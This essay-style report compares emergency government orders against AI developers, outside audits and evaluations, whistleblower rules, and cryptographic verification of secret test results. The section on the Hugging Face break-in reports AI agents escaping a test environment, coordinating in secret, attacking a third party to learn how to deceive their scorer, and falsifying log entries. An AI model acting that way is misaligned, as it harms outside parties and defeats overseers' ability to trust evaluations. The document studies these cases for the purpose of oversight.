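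Presuming that a missing reply made no difference can also seem more reliable than it is. If one reply in ten would change an official's decision, judges who always presume this will be right 90% of the time but wrong in every case where a reply would have mattered.

A court can send an order back to the government and leave it in force in the meantime, instead of excusing the mistake or lifting the order immediately. The D.C. Circuit did this with the designations in *Hesai* and two earlier cases about an Iranian opposition group, and it could have done the same here. The Pentagon would have kept its protection while someone considered Anthropic's arguments, and the judges would not have had to guess the result of that review.

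### Immediately effective orders for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to act quickly more often than the Pentagon's procurement officials do. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. It told the plant's owner about the sleeping, so the owner could answer the charge and knew what to fix.

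The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on orders, 10 CFR 2.202, requires an order to state the violations or dangerous conditions behind it. The commission can make the order effective immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was willful, but it must give its reasons for not waiting. The recipient normally has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing.

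A procedure added in 1992 lets the recipient ask the presiding officer, who is independent of the staff that issued the order, to lift its immediate effect while the rest of the case continues. The recipient must show that the order, or the need to apply it immediately, rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. The commission has described adequate evidence as trustworthy facts that would convince a reasonably cautious person that the charges are true and the order is necessary. The commission's staff has five days to respond to the request.

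Anthropic could have used such a procedure in March. It could have conceded, for argument's sake, that its restrictions were a problem and still asked why the Pentagon had to act on March 3 if it was going to keep using Claude for months. Officials might have had a good answer, such as new contracts they were about to sign, but they would have had to give it within days.

The nuclear procedure favors safety over the company's interests. Even if the presiding officer decides to lift the order's immediate effect, the order stays in force until the commissioners have considered the matter. That limits the risk of reopening a dangerous plant by mistake, but the body responsible for the order makes the final decision before any court review. An AI regulator could make the process more independent by letting an outside judge make that decision.

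The commission has also kept orders secret from the public while showing them to the companies they bind. In February 2002, after the attacks of September 11, it ordered reactor owners to take additional security measures immediately. It withheld the details from the public because they might have helped attackers, but gave them to the owners, who needed them to carry out the order. An AI developer can sometimes obey an order without knowing the reason for it, so officials may overlook the developer's need for the details.

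### Articles 93 and 94 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can ask for risk reduction measures only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers binding. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

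Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an earlier EU regulation on product safety. The authority must state the "exact grounds" for its decision, send the decision to the company without delay and explain how to appeal. Before deciding, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to be heard. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterward and promptly review the decision. Article 18 makes no such exception to the duty to state the grounds.

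| Procedure | Reasons | Reply | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | The secretary may withhold them | Not required by the statute | A federal court, subject to the bar on review |
| Section 4713, urgent case | Later, as far as security allows | After the order, as soon as practicable | The agency head, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Nuclear commission order | In the order | Normally within 20 days | A presiding officer, the commissioners, then a court |
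| EU AI Act, urgent case | In the decision | After the decision, as soon as possible | The Commission, then the EU courts |

The June 12 letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models would not have met the nuclear or European requirements, because it gave no reasons. Under either system, officials could have acted immediately on Amazon's report, but they would have had to write down what they thought the bypass made possible. Anthropic could then have disputed that within days.

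The European rights also have gaps. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not cover a dispute like the Pentagon's. Officials must also follow the Act's confidentiality rules, and Article 94 does not explain how to state exact grounds that come from an intelligence service. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models was due to begin only in August 2026, so the Commission has had little time to show how exact the grounds it gives will be.

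## Checking secret evidence without publishing it

A judge who reads secret evidence can test an official's claim on behalf of people who are not allowed to see it. Outside the courts, a developer or an agency can show the evidence to an auditor, an evaluator or a legislator, but everyone else then has to trust that person. Cryptography can reduce the need for trust by letting the holder of a secret document publish something that outsiders can check for themselves without seeing the document, but it only works for some kinds of claim.

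### Auditors under Illinois law

Illinois was the first state to make AI developers hire outside auditors. SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires each large frontier developer to have an annual audit, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and assesses its internal compliance controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety.

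According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of documents that the developer published with redactions. So someone outside the company can read the redacted passages, which California's law does not guarantee. But the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises, forbid notes and copies, and bind her to confidentiality. Without notes, she will struggle to compare this year's test records with last year's.

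The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the developer. Accounting has had the same problem. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that hid much of its debt. According to The Decoder, Anthropic suggested rating evaluators and assigning them to developers in a June 2026 proposal for regulating AI, so that companies could not choose the most lenient one.

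According to the software vendor Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the audit. The public will learn whether the company followed its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is any good. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for rigorous outside assessment of the safety and security practices themselves.

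### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help attackers and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to read that evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

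Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers, so readers can learn that the redaction is disputed.

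Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture stay off limits. Privacy is a good reason to protect customer data, but if the ban covers usage records, METR would have to rely on Anthropic's account of them in a case like the Fable 5 dispute.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. At the lowest of three levels, they do a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR has similar publication rights.

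Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The disagreement is hard to avoid because the details a company most wants to hide from rivals, such as how it trained a model, can also be the ones an evaluator needs to judge the model's risks.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks their investigations will be valuable, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which are weaker than Altman's pledge. It also called them a first phase, so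 it may still widen access.

Both companies choose who evaluates them. If Anthropic found METR's reports too uncomfortable, it could invite a different evaluator, unless a contract or a law prevented this.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argued that the risk from its models was low. In a 2025 pilot, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. One document was a draft critique by an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments.

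In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work people gave it. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, as well as an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a model with harmful aims, which matters because finding no such aims is reassuring only if the tests would have detected them.

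In May, METR (2026) examined another Anthropic argument, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field.

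Anthropic could truthfully have announced that METR agreed with it, and readers would never have known about the survey. METR prevented this by publishing its reasons. It also published reviews of both the original and revised versions, so readers can see which criticisms it made before Anthropic changed anything.

A pilot that METR ran with four companies earlier in the year offered readers less protection. A company could withdraw at any point without an announcement, and could redact or anonymize its information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the group did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The right to leave silently is the most worrying part, because a company could use it to hide both a bad result and its participation.

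Anthropic's August risk report had no outside review at first. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for one but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the report did include a review by an instance of Mythos 5, which had access to Slack channels, internal documents and code. That review may have caught mistakes, but a reader who doubts Anthropic has little reason to trust a review by Anthropic's own model.

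### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, when AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. It later invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study how the agents had behaved.

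Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, then expanded the collection to about 1,300 after they pointed out gaps. They did not learn until their last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a group project, was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work.

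According to The Decoder's summary, METR had described in July the access that a thorough investigation would require. The actual investigation had only part of that access.

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents; OpenAI had deactivated the other model |
| Complete transcripts | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |
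| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | None, because the origins of the behavior were out of scope |

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and OpenAI agree on much of what happened but disagree about the motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the solutions. METR found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

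The right fix for OpenAI depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get answers, better protection for the answer key would help. If they were trying to make cheating look legitimate, OpenAI also has to check whether it can trust its own test records.

The two reports also seem to conflict about those records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found that about 7% of its transcripts contained false entries, although every case it found was a small and obvious experiment. Both statements could be true if graders and monitors use a different log, but METR guessed that a scorer checking the agents' methods would have read transcripts like the ones METR received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not ask about the apparent conflict beforehand. OpenAI could clear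 this up by saying which logs it meant.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, who could not examine earlier incidents during training, the company's response or its planned repairs. OpenAI's own report shows why its response deserved scrutiny. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that decision.

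OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, except the basic terms of the investigation. It allowed METR to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the agents' exact prompt. METR summarized the prompt, which told agents that they could use only the intended software flaw and would fail if they used another route.

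METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They acknowledged that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their main findings. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze transcripts that were too long to read, and could not rule out that it had misled them about agents running on the same model.

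An investigator with legal powers would not need an invitation. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details in August, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. But prosecutors may lack the expertise to read a million-word transcript. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, both employs specialists and can demand evidence. It lets airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts but writes the conclusions itself.

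### Employees who report a danger

Employees often know about a danger before any outsider asks to see the evidence. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or silencing them by contract. The protection covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

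SB 53 protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not protect someone who takes the evidence to a newspaper. It also leaves out contractors and employees in unrelated jobs, though California's general whistleblower law may protect an employee who reports any legal violation. A federal trade secrets law also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation.

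Large developers in California must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month and inform directors every quarter. Illinois imposes similar duties. Its clearer addition to California's rules is access to a state hotline, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the duties themselves as an advance. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules.

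In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports to Congress. It would protect reports about a wider range of dangers than SB 53 does, including reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts.

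### Overseers who know but cannot speak

Government testers and legislators don't depend on a developer for their salaries, but they may still not be free to use what they learn. For example, officials told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing.

| Who sees the secret | What they may see | Whom they may tell | Who appoints or pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | Unredacted material needed for the audit | State officials; the public, with redactions | The developer |
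| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk staff see, with exceptions | The public, with narrow redactions | Anthropic chose METR |
| Government institute | Usually what a developer agrees to share | Officials; the public if the government allows it | The government |
| Employee protected by SB 53 | What her job gives her access to | State and federal authorities; some people in the company | The developer |
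| Congressional intelligence leaders | What the executive shows them | Sometimes nobody, including their own staff | Voters and fellow legislators |

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, faced the restrictions in the table's last row in 2003. On July 17, Vice President Dick Cheney and intelligence officials briefed him and a few colleagues on the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping program. Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. Because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff or counsel, he wrote, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

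The administration had informed Rockefeller and the others in the room, so it could later say it had informed Congress. But Rockefeller could not find out whether the program was legal or how it worked without breaking the rules under which he had learned of it. A British special advocate also faces limits on whom she can consult, but she at least argues before a judge who can change the decision.

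Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, thought Rockefeller was exaggerating his helplessness, since a senator has considerable power over the executive. The Constitution also protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. But few legislators would disclose secrets based on a briefing they did not fully understand, and a mistake might expose a useful program. Letting Rockefeller bring one lawyer and one engineer with security clearances would have added little risk. A legislator learning about a classified AI benchmark would need the same help.

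Rockefeller also kept a copy of his letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. After *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, he released the letter to prove that he had raised concerns more than two years earlier.

### How a commitment works

A commitment serves the same purpose as Rockefeller's envelope, but nobody has to trust the person who guards the envelope. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any document into a short string of fixed length. A small change to the document produces a completely different string. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 hash.

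Suppose a company finds a software flaw that it cannot yet describe in public. It can commit to its description in five steps:

1. It writes the description, *m*.
2. It generates a long random value, *r*.
3. It joins the two and calculates the hash, *c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*).
4. It publishes *c* and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
5. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaw, it publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the result is *c*.

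The random value *r* stops an attacker from guessing the description. If the description is a single line naming one of 1,000 projects, one of 50 kinds of flaw and one of five levels of severity, there are 250,000 possible lines. Without *r*, an attacker could hash all of them on a laptop in under a second and see which one matched *c*. If *r* is 256 bits long, the attacker would also have to guess which of about 10^77 possible values it has. A long technical report is harder to guess than one line, but a random value is so easy to add that there is little reason to leave it out.

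Anthropic has published hashes for thousands of unrepaired flaws found through Project Glasswing and its related scans. When it reveals a description that matches a hash, outsiders can confirm that the company had written it by the date the hash appeared. They should keep their own copy of the list, because a company that controls the only copy could change it. A match does not prove that the flaw was serious, or even real.

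Commitments also let people cheat by choosing which ones to reveal. A forecaster could commit to both "the model will fail the test" and "the model will pass", then reveal only the correct prediction. Anthropic's hashes are more informative if the company eventually explains every entry, including those that turned out to be duplicates or mistakes.

An official issuing an emergency decision could commit to her reasons and evidence by publishing a hash of them with the order. A judge who read the file a month later could then check that nobody had added to it. This would have been useful in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where Hegseth announced the supply chain designation three days before the date on the risk memo. If the law had required him to publish a hash of the supporting analysis on the day of the announcement, he would have had to produce the analysis first.

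She can also commit to a large file and later reveal only part of it. She hashes each document with its own random value, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value is left. If the file has 1,024 documents, she can later prove that one of them was in it by revealing that document, its random value and ten other hashes. The company could read the document about its own servers while the one about an informant stayed secret.

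### Secure enclaves

A commitment can fix the content of a test report, but it does not show that anyone ran the test. A secure enclave can help show that. It is a protected area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change.

Suppose a government wants to test a model with classified questions. The developer will not share the model's weights, and the government will not share the questions, partly because the developer could train the model on them. They can agree on a program that runs the test and publish the program's hash. Each side then encrypts its secret and sends it to the enclave. The program runs the model on the questions, scores the answers and releases only the score. The chip signs the score and the program's hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. Outsiders can check the signature to see that the agreed program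 produced the score.

In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype called Attestable Audits and used it to run standard safety tests on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, and found that its protection usually slowed language models by less than 7% and had almost no effect on the speed of the largest ones they tried.

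Enclaves can be vulnerable to someone with physical access to the computer. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone attaches equipment costing less than $1,000 to the computer's memory, extracts secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves, and forges their signed statements. A developer undergoing a test may own the machine and might attack it to get a better score, whereas a bank that uses an enclave in its own building has no reason to. The two sides could put the computer in a data center that neither controls, but they would then need to trust its operator and the chip's manufacturer.

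### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a protected chip. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. For a test result, the developer first publishes a commitment *c* to the model's weights *w*. It then proves that it knows weights *w* and a random value *r* for which

*H*(*r* ‖ *w*) = *c* and Score(*w*, *T*) = *s*,

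where *T* is the test and *s* is the score. Outsiders learn *c* and *s* but not the weights. The test questions can stay secret too if the government publishes a commitment to them.

A calculation can be checked without repeating it. A simple example is the check named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, which applies to multiplying tables of numbers. Running a language model consists mostly of such multiplications, on large tables. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks random numbers, say *x* = (1, 2). She calculates B*x* = (17, 23) and then A(B*x*) = (63, 143). C*x* is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 23 instead of 22 in C, C*x* would have been (65, 143), and she would have caught the error.

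With random numbers from a large enough range, a false table almost never passes. The check also takes far less computation than multiplying the tables. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, it takes about 75 million multiplications, while the ordinary method takes about 125 billion. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar but more elaborate checks to hidden numbers, so the checker never sees A or B.

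Producing the proof takes much longer than running the model. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang of the University of Waterloo introduced zkLLM, which could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in less than 15 minutes on a single AI chip. Running the model normally on the same input would take about a second or less. The proof took up less than 200 kilobytes, and checking it took a few seconds. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, produced a proof for the smallest version of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, but that model dates from 2019 and is about a hundredth the size of the 13-billion-parameter model.

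On these figures, short tests are more practical than they may sound. If each of 1,000 questions needs one 15-minute proof, the test takes 250 hours of chip time, or about $500 at $2 an hour. Testing a model 100 times larger would cost $50,000 if the cost grew in proportion to size. A frontier developer could afford that, but nobody seems to have shown that the method works at that scale.

Tests of agents are much harder. zkLLM's experiment covered about 2,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Many transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens. At the same rate, a proof for one transcript of five million tokens would take about 25 days, even for the smaller model, and METR had about 1,300 transcripts. In practice each proof would take longer, because a model does more computation per token when the transcript is long.

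Most systems also convert the model's arithmetic to whole numbers by rounding, so the proof applies to a rounded version of the model, whose answers may occasionally differ from the original's.

### What a proof can establish

A secure enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can show that a specified model produced the reported result on a specified test, but not that the test was appropriate, an informant was truthful or an order was proportionate. The Fable 5 dispute illustrates both the uses and the limits of these methods.

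| Disputed claim | What cryptography could show | What a person would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | That a particular older model gave certain answers to the prompts in Amazon's report | Whether those answers amounted to the same ability |
| The bypass did not unlock serious attacks | That a set of harder tests produced a certain score | Whether the tests resembled real attacks and whether someone more skilled would have done better |
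| Nobody misused the bypass | That a stated search of a committed log found nothing | Whether the log was complete and the search would have recognized misuse |
| A China-linked group had access to Mythos | That an intelligence report existed by a certain date | Whether its source was honest and well informed |
| Officials had to act that evening | When they committed to their reasons | Whether the danger justified cutting off every foreign user |

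Customers also need a way to confirm that the model they are using matches the commitment, because a proof about a different model is no use to them. An enclave could sign a statement confirming the match whenever the model runs.

A more basic difficulty is that proving a computation correct does not show that its input is true. A developer's proof that a program had correctly searched all 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts would hold even though agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. Similarly, a proof of the arithmetic in Anthropic's staff survey would not have revealed that someone had recorded a missing answer as a "no". METR found that mistake by looking at the responses.

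Cryptography can nevertheless make human investigators less dependent on the company. METR looked for signs that the transcripts had been edited and found none, but it had to accept OpenAI's word that they were unredacted. If OpenAI had published a cryptographic commitment to its logs every hour as it recorded them, METR could have checked that the transcripts it received had not changed since July. It could also have asked about any committed record missing from the collection, and OpenAI would have had to produce it or explain why not.
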